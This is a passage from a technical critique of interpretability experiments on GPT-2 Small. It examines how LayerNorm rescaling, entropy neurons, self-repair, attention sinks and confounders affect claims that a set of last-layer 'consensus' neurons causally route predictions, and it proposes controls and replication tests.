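s(r + m)² = s(r)² + s(m)² + 2 · cov(r, m)

If m is unrelated to r, their covariance is near zero and adding m raises s. Removing m then lowers s, so the contributions from the embedding and the other layers grow by a factor of s(r + m) / s(r). If m mostly cancels part of r, the covariance is negative and those contributions may shrink instead.

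A four-entry residual stream and a three-token vocabulary are enough to show the effect. Let r = (3, −3, 3, −3) be the stream without the MLP output, let m = (4, 4, −4, −4) be the MLP output, and suppose LayerNorm has no learned scale or shift. The standard deviation of r is 3, and that of r + m = (7, 1, −1, −7) is 5. Suppose also that the unembedding matrix responds only to the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), with weights of 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for tokens A, B and C. The MLP output contains none of this pattern (4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0), so it does not directly change any token's score.

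| | Intact | MLP output zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3 |
| Scores of A, B and C | 1.8, 0.6, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |

The tokens are in the same order in both columns, but the model is more confident without the layer, meaning that it gives more probability to the top candidates. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty, compares the layer's flattening of the probabilities to raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax.

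Now suppose the next token is A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Removing the layer raises the mean loss from 0.803 to 0.870 nats and the true token's average probability from 0.530 to 0.618. So a layer that only lowers confidence can improve perplexity while reducing the average probability of the true token, which is the combination Balogh found at high consensus.

In GPT-2 the ranking can also shift slightly. The model adds b after dividing, so b's contribution to the scores stays the same size while the rest grows or shrinks.

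### Entropy neurons

The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues picked out in GPT-2 Small's last layer seem to work much like the MLP output in this example. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so high entropy means low confidence.

The six neurons have long output vectors, but when projected through the unembedding matrix, these vectors change all the token scores by similar amounts. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Training penalised large weights, so a long vector with no use should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that these neurons did something other than change the scores directly.

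They decomposed the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the scores respond to each. The response falls sharply around direction 755, and the remaining directions, about a dozen, have almost no effect on the scores. They call these an effective null space. All six neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within it, so they can lengthen the stream, and therefore change s, without favouring any token.

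To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation a_i with its average ā_i. With w_i for the neuron's output vector, the final stream x becomes

x₋ᵢ = x + (ā_i − a_i) w_i

They then calculated two effects on the loss:

total effect = average of | loss(U · LN(x₋ᵢ)) − loss(U · LN(x)) |

direct effect = average of | loss(U · LN*(x₋ᵢ)) − loss(U · LN(x)) |

where LN* divides by the intact run's standard deviation:

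LN*(x₋ᵢ) = g · (x₋ᵢ − mean(x₋ᵢ)) / s(x) + b

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was clearly larger than the direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total.

Both formulas average absolute changes, so a neuron that helps at some tokens and hurts at others can have a large total effect but make little difference to perplexity. N2378 slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where the model is confidently wrong. When the text repeated itself, holding N2378 down to its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) explores whether such neurons regulate how readily a model copies from its context.

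Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation in one LayerNorm after another with a constant while fine-tuning the models. Setting any of three last-layer entropy neurons to its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons but did not eliminate their effect, so not all of the change came from removing LayerNorm.

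Their "direct effect" includes the rescaling, and for a last-layer neuron it corresponds to Stolfo's total effect. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, estimates that held the scale fixed differed from this direct effect by 49% of its average size. The rescaling is therefore too large to ignore, even for components not identified as entropy neurons.

### The same neurons in Balogh's exception handler

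In the April sequel, Balogh sorts the 20 neurons he calls the exception handler into three groups. These 20 include five of the six entropy neurons.

| Group | Number of neurons | Entropy neurons in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 5 | N2123, N2910, N1611 |
| Differentiators | 10 | N584, N2378 |
| Specialists | 5 | None |

Of the six neurons, only N2870 is missing from the list of 20. Two unrelated lists of these sizes from a layer of 3,072 neurons would share 0.04 neurons on average, although both searches favoured conspicuous neurons, which makes overlap more likely. The sequel doesn't cite Stolfo's paper, and Balogh explains these neurons without reference to the LayerNorm scale. The following interpretation is an inference from the matching neuron indices, and neither paper tests it.

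The overlap could explain why the Core accounts for 54% of the output norm on the exception path, yet removing it raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh calls the Core's output a constant offset that the residual stream already supplies. But removing a long vector would also have little effect on perplexity if the vector pointed in directions that barely affect the scores.

A vector at right angles to the rest of the residual stream increases the stream's length only modestly. For example, a vector 46% as long as the rest makes the stream about 10% longer.

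Second, a small change in scale raises the loss only slightly if the model's confidence is already about right. If the scores grow by a fraction ε, the mean loss rises by roughly ½Vε², where V is the average variance of the scores under the model's own probabilities. A perplexity rise of 0.2% is 0.002 nats per token. If the whole rise came from the 11.3% of tokens where N2123 is highly active, the loss on those tokens would rise by an average of 0.018 nats. With V = 4, for example, a change in scale of just under 10% would produce that rise.

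This also casts doubt on Balogh's description of the Core as a "vocabulary reset" towards words such as "the" and "in". He bases it partly on which tokens the output vectors promote, but for the three entropy neurons, those tokens depend only on the small part of each vector that directly affects the logits. The description may suit the other two Core neurons, N740 and N2044, better. In his example "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", adding the Core's output moved the prediction from "moon" towards "the". If "the" overtook "moon", a change of scale is unlikely to explain everything.

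The lower confidence at full consensus is harder to attribute to the Core, because N2123 is mostly quiet there. But Balogh reports that N2123's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the "consensus mean", presumably the average direction of the consensus neurons. If N2123's vector lies almost entirely in the null space, then at least about 70% of that average direction's squared length (0.838²) does too. So the consensus neurons may also act largely through the scale, lengthening the stream at tokens where they fire and lowering the model's confidence. Balogh takes the same similarity to mean that both sets of neurons push towards the same safe vocabulary.

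Two results count against a simple version of this account. At full consensus, the layer moves the true token into first place more often than out of it, which rescaling alone would rarely do. Also, when Stolfo and colleagues suppressed the activation of N2123 or N584 in repeated text, entropy rose slightly, so these neurons sometimes increase confidence. A neuron can do this if its output cancels something already in the null space, which reduces the norm of the residual stream.

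A fixed-scale ablation would test the idea:

1. Run the intact model and save r, the layer's activations, the scale s(x) and the consensus level at every position.
2. Remove a group of neurons, such as the three entropy neurons in the Core.
3. Calculate the new loss twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with the saved scale.
4. Average the signed changes in loss by consensus level, along with the absolute changes.

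If the entropy-neuron account is right, using the saved scale should remove most of the absolute change for the three shared neurons, but not for N740 and N2044. If the three neurons instead reset the vocabulary, most of their change should remain. Removing the whole layer at 7/7 with the saved scale would show whether rescaling causes the drop in average probability there.

The direct effect and the rescaling interact, so the split depends on which one the experimenter changes first. Repeating the calculation with the intact stream and the ablated run's scale would show how much the order affects the split.

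Baroni and colleagues also released a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. Repeating Balogh's experiment on this model would avoid the rescaling, but the fine-tuning used to remove LayerNorm may have changed when the neurons fire.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

In an earlier layer, the measured damage also depends on self-repair, in which later components compensate for part of what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they ablated the attention heads that supply "John", other heads partly replaced them. McGrath and colleagues found the same thing when they ablated whole layers of a larger model, and called it the Hydra effect.

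Suppose an early MLP layer raises the true token's score by 3, and a later head normally responds by subtracting 1. Zeroing the layer's output removes the 3, but the head also stops subtracting 1. The score therefore falls by only 2, which understates the layer's normal contribution.

Whether the later head was already subtracting 1, or changed its behaviour because of the ablation, is the subject of a recent dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each they found one or two neurons that carry 53% to 57% of the model's verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none and −1 is the signal of the opposite answer. For each later component they measured its contribution to the verdict, E, and fitted

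E = own + γλ

A straight, sloping line means that a component responds to the signal even in the intact model, whereas one that switches on only when the signal is lost would give a flat line with a bend. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of those 68, so these components already opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and ablation only reduced that opposition. In GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads showed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

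The other 16 components had positive slopes, so they reinforced the signal. Ablating a layer that feeds such components also removes their reinforcement, which makes the damage exceed the layer's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words about truth and studied only one position in one kind of prompt, so the 52-to-16 ratio may not hold elsewhere.

Their dose scale shows a problem with comparing groups under zero ablation, which can weaken the correct answer in one group and strengthen it in the other. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves it past 3, the value for the opposite answer, and gives a dose of −4. On the false statement, the same change moves the activation further from 5, which exaggerates the existing signal and gives a dose of +4.

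*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads in Pythia-410M, one after another, that retrieve information from the context. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all their strength. That loss fits the idea that the opposition was already present in the intact model, but the backup response is harder to explain this way. When the experiment removed the ten heads' output only from the backup heads' direct input, the backup heads barely responded, so the signal that triggers them must take another route.

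*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find such backups. It removes the main components, then checks which others have become important. This method could also help with token groups. If zeroing layer 7 does little damage at one group of tokens, removing it together with its suspected backups could show whether the layer matters little there or later layers compensate for its loss. Such compensation could affect any attempt to extend Balogh's test to earlier layers.

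No later layer can repair the loss of layer 11's MLP output, but the final LayerNorm can partly offset it. Suppose the residual stream's support for the true token is 4, with 2 from the MLP, and removing the MLP lowers the stream's standard deviation from 5 to 4. The token's score falls from 4/5 to 2/4. With the scale fixed at 5, it would have fallen to 2/5, so the rescaling recovers a quarter of the loss.

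Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which may not change the norm of the residual stream much. Removing a whole layer's output could change it far more.

### The first token and the attention sink

Self-repair can make an ablation look less harmful than it otherwise would. Ablating an early MLP layer at the first token of a sequence can look more harmful, because later attention heads may depend on an unusually large activation there.

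*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured how large these activations get in Pythia-410M on text from WikiText-103. One entry of the first token's residual stream reached 17,536 at layer 8. In a version of the model with gated attention, which lets a head reduce its own output, no entry at any token exceeded 378.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found massive activations at the first position in nearly all the models tested, whichever token was there. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt and moves its vector towards a direction that triggers the massive activation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in activation size to one layer, after which the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input and attention sinks appear.

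Ran-Milo and colleagues examined how this works in GPT-2 Small. One term in the attention score comes from a learned bias, and it raises or lowers a position's score by the same amount for all later tokens. The first MLP layer turns the first position's encoding into a vector with very large values in a few entries, the ones to which the bias term responds most. Across the fourth to eleventh layers, they measured the average share of attention from tokens in the second half of each sequence that went to the first position.

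| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Exchange the raw encodings of positions 1 and 2 after the first MLP layer | 0.557 |
| Exchange the MLP-processed encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Skip every MLP layer | 0.283 |

The sink follows the encoding that has passed through the MLP layer, not the token or its raw position. But half of the sink remains without any MLP layers, so they are not its only cause.

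Large activations and sinks are less closely linked than results from LLaMA3 8B alone suggest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the sink in that model by zeroing one MLP output, which also kept the first token's vector within twice the length of the others. But in GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues attribute the largest jump in the first token's length, from about 500 to 3,600, to attention in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, the vector's length stayed between about 300 and 500, yet the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55% to 45%.

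Losing the sink can greatly increase perplexity. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises earlier work on models that save memory by keeping only recent tokens available to attention. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored it. Removing those tokens is a harsher intervention than zeroing one MLP output, and none of these experiments measures how zeroing one output affects perplexity. Qin and colleagues found that the few neurons whose removal wrecks a model tend to be in the output matrices of MLP layers near the ends of the network. Some of these neurons may support the sink, but the experiments don't establish this.

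A single position per sequence can decide the result of a token-group ablation. Suppose that zeroing an early MLP layer at any token in group X or Y adds 0.1 nats of loss at that token because its own MLP output is missing. Suppose also that zeroing the layer at the first position breaks the sink, which adds another 0.5 nats at every later position. The first position's vector is similar across prompts, so the same neurons tend to fire there, and nearly all first positions may fall into one group. If that group is X, zeroing the layer at X will appear six times as damaging as zeroing it at Y (0.6 against 0.1 nats), although the layer's local effect is the same in both groups.

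Other tokens can cause the same problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that full stops and line breaks can develop large activations in a similar way. Paragraph breaks are common in the April version of Balogh's 0/7 group, so a similar grouping in an early layer could put many sink-like tokens together.

The damage appears at later positions, so leaving the first token's loss out of the average won't help. The experimenter should run the ablation once with the MLP output at the first position left intact and once with that position ablated too, and report both results. Checking how much attention the first position receives in each run would show whether the attention sink is still present.

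This problem nearly disappears at layer 11, because the 488 first positions affect only their own predictions and make up 0.1% of Balogh's sample. But if all of them fell in the March paper's 0/7 group, they would make up about 4% of it, and an extra nat of damage at each would account for 0.04 of that group's 0.360 nats.

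## Other differences between the token groups

Balogh controlled whether layer 11's MLP output was present at a token, but each token's consensus level depended on the text. Comparing the same token with and without that output is therefore an experiment, while comparing 0/7 tokens with 7/7 tokens is closer to a survey. If a drug helps grey-haired patients more than others, the reason may be their age rather than their hair. Similarly, removing the MLP output may hurt predictions more at 0/7 tokens because of something other than their consensus level.

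### The size of the removed output

The layer's output vector is much longer at 0/7 than at 7/7, and removing a longer vector tends to increase the loss more, whichever neurons produced it. Dividing each level's added loss by its average output norm gives a rough idea of how much this difference in length matters.

| Consensus level | Average output norm | Added loss (nats) | Added loss per 100 units of norm |
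| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0/7 | 194.1 | 0.360 | 0.19 |
| 1/7 | 155.5 | 0.282 | 0.18 |
| 2/7 | 126.1 | 0.275 | 0.22 |
| 3/7 | 102.4 | 0.237 | 0.23 |
| 4/7 | 88.6 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 5/7 | 82.3 | 0.162 | 0.20 |
| 6/7 | 76.2 | 0.137 | 0.18 |
| 7/7 | 70.0 | 0.096 | 0.14 |

The last column shows no downward trend from 0/7 to 6/7. Only 7/7 is clearly lower, about a quarter below 0/7. So most of the change in damage across the groups accompanies a change in output size.

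Dividing by the norm is crude because loss may not grow in proportion to it. Near a well-calibrated prediction, loss grows more like the square of a small change. Dividing by the squared norm instead would make 7/7 tokens about twice as sensitive as 0/7 tokens. Because of the final LayerNorm, a vector's effect also depends on its norm relative to that of the rest of the residual stream, and Balogh doesn't report this relative norm by level.

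A better check would remove the same relative amount everywhere. With x_t for the final stream r_t + m_t, the experimenter would replace it with

x_t − c · ‖x_t‖ · m_t / ‖m_t‖

where c is a small constant such as 0.05. This takes away a piece of the layer's output whose length is always 5% of the stream's. If 0/7 tokens still suffer most, size isn't the whole explanation.

Whether to adjust for the size of the layer's output depends on the claim. If the claim is that the layer does more at 0/7, a larger output is part of doing more, and adjusting for it would remove the effect of interest. If the claim is that the seven neurons identify tokens where the layer's output is especially useful, the consensus level should predict damage better than output size does.

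Adjusting for the size of the perturbation can reverse a result. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of features from a learned dictionary. It compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with equally rare features from an untrained one. Removing the trained features changed the model's predictions 0.683 times as much as removing the untrained ones (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961), but 1.687 times as much per unit of perturbation size (1.171 to 2.498).

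### How predictable the next token is

In the March data, the intact model has a perplexity of 5.4 at 0/7 and 39.5 at 7/7. In the simplest case, this difference would slightly increase the damage at 7/7 relative to 0/7, against the gradient. If the layer raised the true token's score by 1 everywhere, removing it would add 0.88 nats to the loss at a token with probability 1/5.4 and 0.98 nats at one with probability 1/39.5.

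The layer probably can't raise the true token's score equally in every context. It can help more when the context nearly determines the next word than when dozens of continuations are reasonable, so removing it can worsen predictions more in predictable contexts. The 0/7 group might show a large rise in perplexity for this reason alone.

The obvious check is to compare levels among equally predictable tokens, but sorting tokens by the intact model's loss, L, would bias the comparison. The change in loss is L′ − L, so choosing tokens with a low L favours those where the layer happened to help. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience. Researchers find no overall change in firing after a manipulation, so they divide the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that started low then seem to increase their firing, but chance variation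 in the first measurement can produce this effect by itself.

GPT-2 Medium's loss on the same tokens would be a safer measure of predictability, since the two models share a vocabulary. The experimenter could sort positions into narrow bands by that loss and compare consensus levels within each band.

The April results make it less likely that easy tokens alone explain the difference between the groups. In that paper, Balogh found the next token harder to predict at 0/7 than at 7/7, yet the layer raised the true token's average probability most at 0/7. The two papers used different firing rules and measures of benefit, so this isn't a clean test.

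### Token type and frequency

Balogh's March levels seem to put function words at one end. Any sorting that does this would produce a gradient if the last layer is especially useful for predicting the word after a function word.

To test this, one can compare each word with itself. For a token v, let d̄(v, 0) be the average added loss where v occurs at 0/7, and d̄(v, 7) the average where it occurs at 7/7. The adjusted difference is

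Σ w_v · [ d̄(v, 0) − d̄(v, 7) ]

where w_v is v's share of the 0/7 group, counting only tokens that occur often enough at both levels. If "the" loses as much at 7/7 as at 0/7, and other words behave the same way, the sum will be near zero.

The April sequel claims that the link between consensus and predictability holds "after controlling for frequency". The supporting figures are average top-candidate probabilities at each consensus level, which don't compare tokens of similar frequency.

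Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, compared rare and common tokens in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. Liu matched each rare token with a common token of nearly the same length, with the same part of speech, a similar position in the sentence and, where possible, the same syntactic role. Liu then replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, one neuron at a time, and found 15 to 20 neurons with an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens, but no such group for common ones. The tokens were not matched on how well the model predicts them before ablation. Rare tokens are harder to predict, and that could still explain some of the difference.

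Balogh's work on GPT-2 Medium is evidence against explaining the differences by token type. He first thought that function words needed the MLP's nonlinearity, then withdrew the idea. At the last layer, token features explained only 0.8% of the variance in how much loss increased when a linear map replaced the MLP. The correlation between tokens' average increases was 0.041 across two samples of Wikipedia and −0.062 between Wikipedia and LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages. For the word "side", the average increase was 0.42 nats in Wikipedia and 0.08 in LAMBADA.

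These results bear on which tokens need an MLP layer, but linear replacement and zero ablation measure different things. If the layer shifts the prediction in a fixed way after each function word, a linear map may preserve most of that shift, while zeroing the layer removes it. Token type could therefore matter little for linear replacement but a lot for zero ablation.

Low explained variance also doesn't rule out a steep gradient between groups. In Balogh's March table, the average added loss has a standard deviation of 0.059 nats across consensus levels, weighted by group size. If the change in loss at individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the consensus level explains about 0.35% of the variance. Token features that explain 0.8% could produce a gradient at least as large.

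One of Balogh's comparisons suggests a bigger role for token type. He trained classifiers to find the positions that need the full MLP, and scored them by how often they ranked a position that needs it above one that doesn't (0.5 is chance). At layer 23, a classifier using the whole input scored 0.609, and one using only the contribution of context scored 0.605. A classifier using only the token's embedding scored 0.567, which he takes as evidence that word identity adds nothing. But a classifier using token type scored 0.607, as good as the one using context.

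### Position and document

The last layer may be more useful throughout documents that contain many 0/7 tokens. For example, articles full of foreign names might have many 0/7 tokens, and the layer might help with names in general. The 0/7 group would then show more damage even if consensus level made no difference within any article.

The token groups may also differ in their position in the sequence. The attention layers have less preceding text to use for tokens near the start, and the last MLP layer may function differently there. If 0/7 tokens are unusually common near the start, position may explain part of the gradient.

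To check for document effects, the experimenter can subtract each sequence's average change in loss from the change at each of its positions, then compare levels using the remainders. To check for position effects, they can compare levels within bands such as tokens 1 to 50, 51 to 200 and 201 to 1,023.

Another option is to match on several variables at once, pairing each 0/7 position with a 7/7 position that has the same token, similar predictability and a similar place in the sequence. There are about 11 positions at 7/7 for each one at 0/7, which leaves some choice of matches. Some tokens will rarely occur at both levels, though, and dropping them limits the result to the remaining tokens.

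### Neurons chosen for what they track

Balogh chose the consensus neurons in a way that was likely to link them to the size of the MLP output. Removing a larger output usually does more damage, so some gradient in damage across the token groups was likely even before he ran the ablation.

This is a form of circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The usual risk is that the choice picks up noise, but that is a small problem here because Balogh compared firing rates on about 125,000 tokens with small remainders and 25,000 with large ones. Shifts of 59 to 80 percentage points can't be chance, and selecting neurons on new Wikipedia text would probably give the same ones.

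The larger problem is that the test's result partly reflects something already known. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls this circular analysis of knowledge, as opposed to circular analysis of noise, and recommends comparing a new result with a benchmark model that captures existing knowledge. Held-out text doesn't help, because linear misses, output size and damage will also be linked in new text.

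A suitable benchmark would group tokens by output norm instead of by the seven neurons. The 2.3% of tokens with the largest norms would form the first group, the next 3.8% the second, and so on, to match Balogh's group sizes. If ablating the layer raises perplexity by 43% or more in the first group, the consensus level is no better than output norm at finding tokens that depend on the layer. A second benchmark would sort tokens by the size of the linear miss, which Balogh used to select the neurons.

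### A random-neuron control for damage

Balogh reported no perplexity figures for his random sets of neurons. A few of those sets beat the real neurons on output norm, so some may well also have matched the gradient in perplexity damage.

The missing control is cheap, because at layer 11 every grouping of the tokens can use the same two saved losses.

1. Divide the Wikipedia articles into two halves, keeping each article whole.
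2. On one half, select seven neurons by Balogh's rule.
3. On the other half, save both losses at every position and record which of the 3,072 neurons fire.
4. Count how many of the selected seven fire at each position, and correlate this count with the change in loss.
5. Draw 1,000 random sets of seven neurons with similar firing rates, and repeat step 4 for each.
6. Build another 1,000 sets by search. For each, sort the tokens in the selection half by some unrelated feature of the layer's output, such as its component along a random direction, and apply Balogh's selection rule to that sorting. Then repeat step 4.

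The correlation is a better statistic than the gap between 0/7 and 7/7 because neurons that fire independently at high rates are almost never all silent on the same token. A random set might have only a few dozen tokens at 0/7, too few for a reliable average. The sets in step 6 show how much of the gradient comes from searching through 3,072 neurons for large shifts of any kind.

Experiments that remove the neurons themselves need more careful matching. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares sets of neurons linked to a concept with random sets of the same size, and warns that "ablation rewards size". A few random sets included neurons the model depends on heavily. The spread of damage kept growing as more random sets were drawn, so the paper measures each concept set's damage against the random mean, in nats. By the end of training, only 8 of the 16 concept sets did more damage than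 any of the 320 random sets.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses stricter controls for a small set of neurons whose removal makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with large weights hurt performance but didn't reproduce the collapse. Another control replaced each chosen neuron with a random one from the same part of the same layer. A comparable control for the consensus neurons would use other layer-11 neurons with similar firing rates and output vector lengths.

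### Huang's held-out test

Huang's study of attention heads in GPT-2 Small illustrates the uses and limits of such controls. Huang generated 200 examples of the four-word copying task and used half of them to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage. Huang used the other half only to measure the damage from removing those heads.

The five chosen heads were compared with two sets of 1,000 random draws. In the first set, each draw took any five of the model's 144 heads. In the second, each draw took the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, which matters because four of those five were in the first two layers.

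| Heads | Average damage on held-out examples (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 draws, 1,000 for each comparison, matched the chosen heads. Huang therefore got the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, for both comparisons.

Huang then tested whether the damage was specific to copying by measuring how much the same heads mattered for simple addition. The damage from the chosen heads was 0.139 nats greater for copying than for addition, compared with 0.011 nats for random heads, but 7.8% of the random draws showed a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did. In a preplanned rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The chosen heads matter more than random heads, but there is no good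 evidence in GPT-2 Small that they matter specifically for copying. In DistilGPT2, heads chosen by the same method passed the specificity test.

Balogh's result needs a similar test, because almost any damage to the model might hurt predictions more at 0/7 tokens than at other tokens. One could zero layer 11's attention output at each position, or add a random vector of fixed relative length to the final stream, and then group the increases in loss by the original consensus levels. If these interventions produce the same gradient across consensus levels, the gradient isn't specific to the MLP layer.

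### Replication in other models

Balogh looked for the firing pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large using the same eight neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small. But neuron numbers don't correspond across models. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change the layer's output, so neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium is no more related to N2123 in GPT-2 Small than any other neuron in that layer is.

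Few neurons have a counterpart even in models of the same design. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five random initializations. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs.

The test on GPT-2 Medium also used layer 11, which is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but in the middle of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. All seven borrowed neurons were inactive on 58% of tokens, and neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven fired.

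In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, Balogh reports a mild gradient that is "far weaker" than in GPT-2 Small and runs in the opposite direction. As the count rose from 0/7 to 3/7, neuron 2123 fired more often (from 1.6% to 10.1% of tokens) and the average output norm grew from 40.8 to 47.0. Eight arbitrary neurons with slightly correlated firing could easily produce this pattern.

Balogh acknowledges the numbering problem in an appendix and leaves a proper search to future work. In the main text, he nevertheless says that the pattern doesn't replicate cleanly in larger models, and suggests that small models may switch sharply because they lack the capacity for anything smoother. The tests don't support either statement, because he didn't search for each model's own consensus neurons. In April he predicted that larger models would have an equivalent structure in their last layer, and listed this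 as untested.

A replication would repeat the selection at layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium and layer 35 of GPT-2 Large, then zero that layer's output and compare the consensus levels on held-out text. Balogh reports no ablation by consensus level for either model. GPT-2 Small models trained from other random starts would be a better first test, because the size and design would stay the same. Both of his studies of GPT-2 Small use only Wikipedia text, so fiction or computer code would also be worth trying, especially since his token lists for GPT-2 Medium did not transfer to fiction.

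As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the consensus-level ablation. Liu's study is the closest in setting, since it also measures how neurons in a model's last MLP layer affect different groups of tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the influential neurons did not cluster significantly more than random neurons (a score of 0.11 against 0.09, p = 0.42). But Liu chose neurons by their effect on the loss and grouped tokens by frequency, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts Balogh's finding that seven neurons in GPT-2 Small become inactive together.

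## Does the result show that the neurons matter?

Balogh presents the ablation of layer 11 as causal evidence for the neuron pattern. In the abstract of the March paper, he writes that it "confirms the routing is functional". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The consensus level predicts how much removing the layer's output hurts the model's predictions.
2. Removing the output is an intervention, not just an observation.
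3. Therefore the consensus pattern has a causal role in the model's predictions.

Both premises are true of the March data, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The intervention changed the layer's output and left every neuron firing as before. It shows how much the output affects the loss at each consensus level. The same token never had two different consensus levels, so the experiment can't show what difference the level makes.

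### Effect modification

Epidemiologists would call the consensus level an effect modifier, a variable that predicts how large a treatment's effect is. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) separates this from interaction, where changing two variables together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. An experimenter needs to change only one variable to show effect modification, but both to show interaction.

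D is the outcome. Its first subscript is 1 if the experimenter gives the treatment and 0 if not. It has a second subscript when the experimenter also sets the other variable, Q.

effect modification: the mean of (D₁ − D₀) where Q = 1 differs from the mean of (D₁ − D₀) where Q = 0

interaction: the mean of (D₁₁ − D₀₁) differs from the mean of (D₁₀ − D₀₀)

In the first definition, Q only sorts the subjects into groups. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of asking whether attending weekly religious services affects people born in Australia differently from people born in Egypt. One can ask this without imagining a change to anyone's birthplace.

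In the March experiment, the treatment is setting the layer's output to zero, the outcome is the loss on the next token, and Q is the consensus level. Zeroing the output adds more loss at 0/7 than at 7/7, which meets the definition of effect modification. The treatment also doesn't change Q, as VanderWeele requires.

His medical example is a blood pressure drug whose effect depends on a person's genotype, which also influences hair colour. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in people with a certain gene variant and by 4 points in everyone else. Suppose 80% of red-haired people have the variant, compared with 20% of other people.

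red hair: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points

other hair: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points

A randomised trial would correctly find that the drug works almost twice as well in red-haired people, but dyeing someone's hair red wouldn't change their blood pressure or the drug's effect on it.

VanderWeele and Robins show in *Four Types of Effect Modification* (2007) that this kind of weighted average applies generally. A variable can modify a treatment's effect without influencing the outcome, as long as it is associated with something that does. They call hair colour an effect modifier "by proxy" because it is a consequence of the genotype.

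In layer 11, the residual stream r_t corresponds to the genotype. It determines the consensus level and, together with the true next token, how much removing the layer's output raises the loss. The consensus level could therefore predict the rise in loss just because both depend on r_t.

The hair example is too strong in one respect. Hair colour has no effect on blood pressure, but the seven consensus neurons do add something to the residual stream, and losing that may cause part of the damage. The March experiment can't isolate their effect because it also removes the output of the other 3,065 neurons.

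Matching the token groups more closely would help show what the consensus level is a proxy for, but not what the neurons do. Two tokens with the same r_t always have the same consensus level. To learn what the neurons do, an experimenter has to change their activations without changing r_t.

If removing layer 11 had done the same damage at every consensus level, the result would have been just as inconclusive, because the seven neurons might still have mattered. VanderWeele describes a similar case, in which a diet drug that works better with exercise is given to children, and those who exercise more also eat more sugar. The sugar could hide the benefit of exercise, making the drug appear equally effective in active and inactive children.

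### How neurons can fire together without affecting each other

Neurons in the same layer don't receive input from one another, so N2123 can't trigger the rest of layer 11. A shared input is enough to produce the pattern. For example, suppose all eight neurons respond to a single quantity u in the layer's input. Before GELU, each consensus neuron receives u + 1 and N2123 receives −u − 1.

| u | Activation of each consensus neuron | Activation of N2123 |
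| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.996 | −0.004 |
| −3 | −0.045 | 1.955 |

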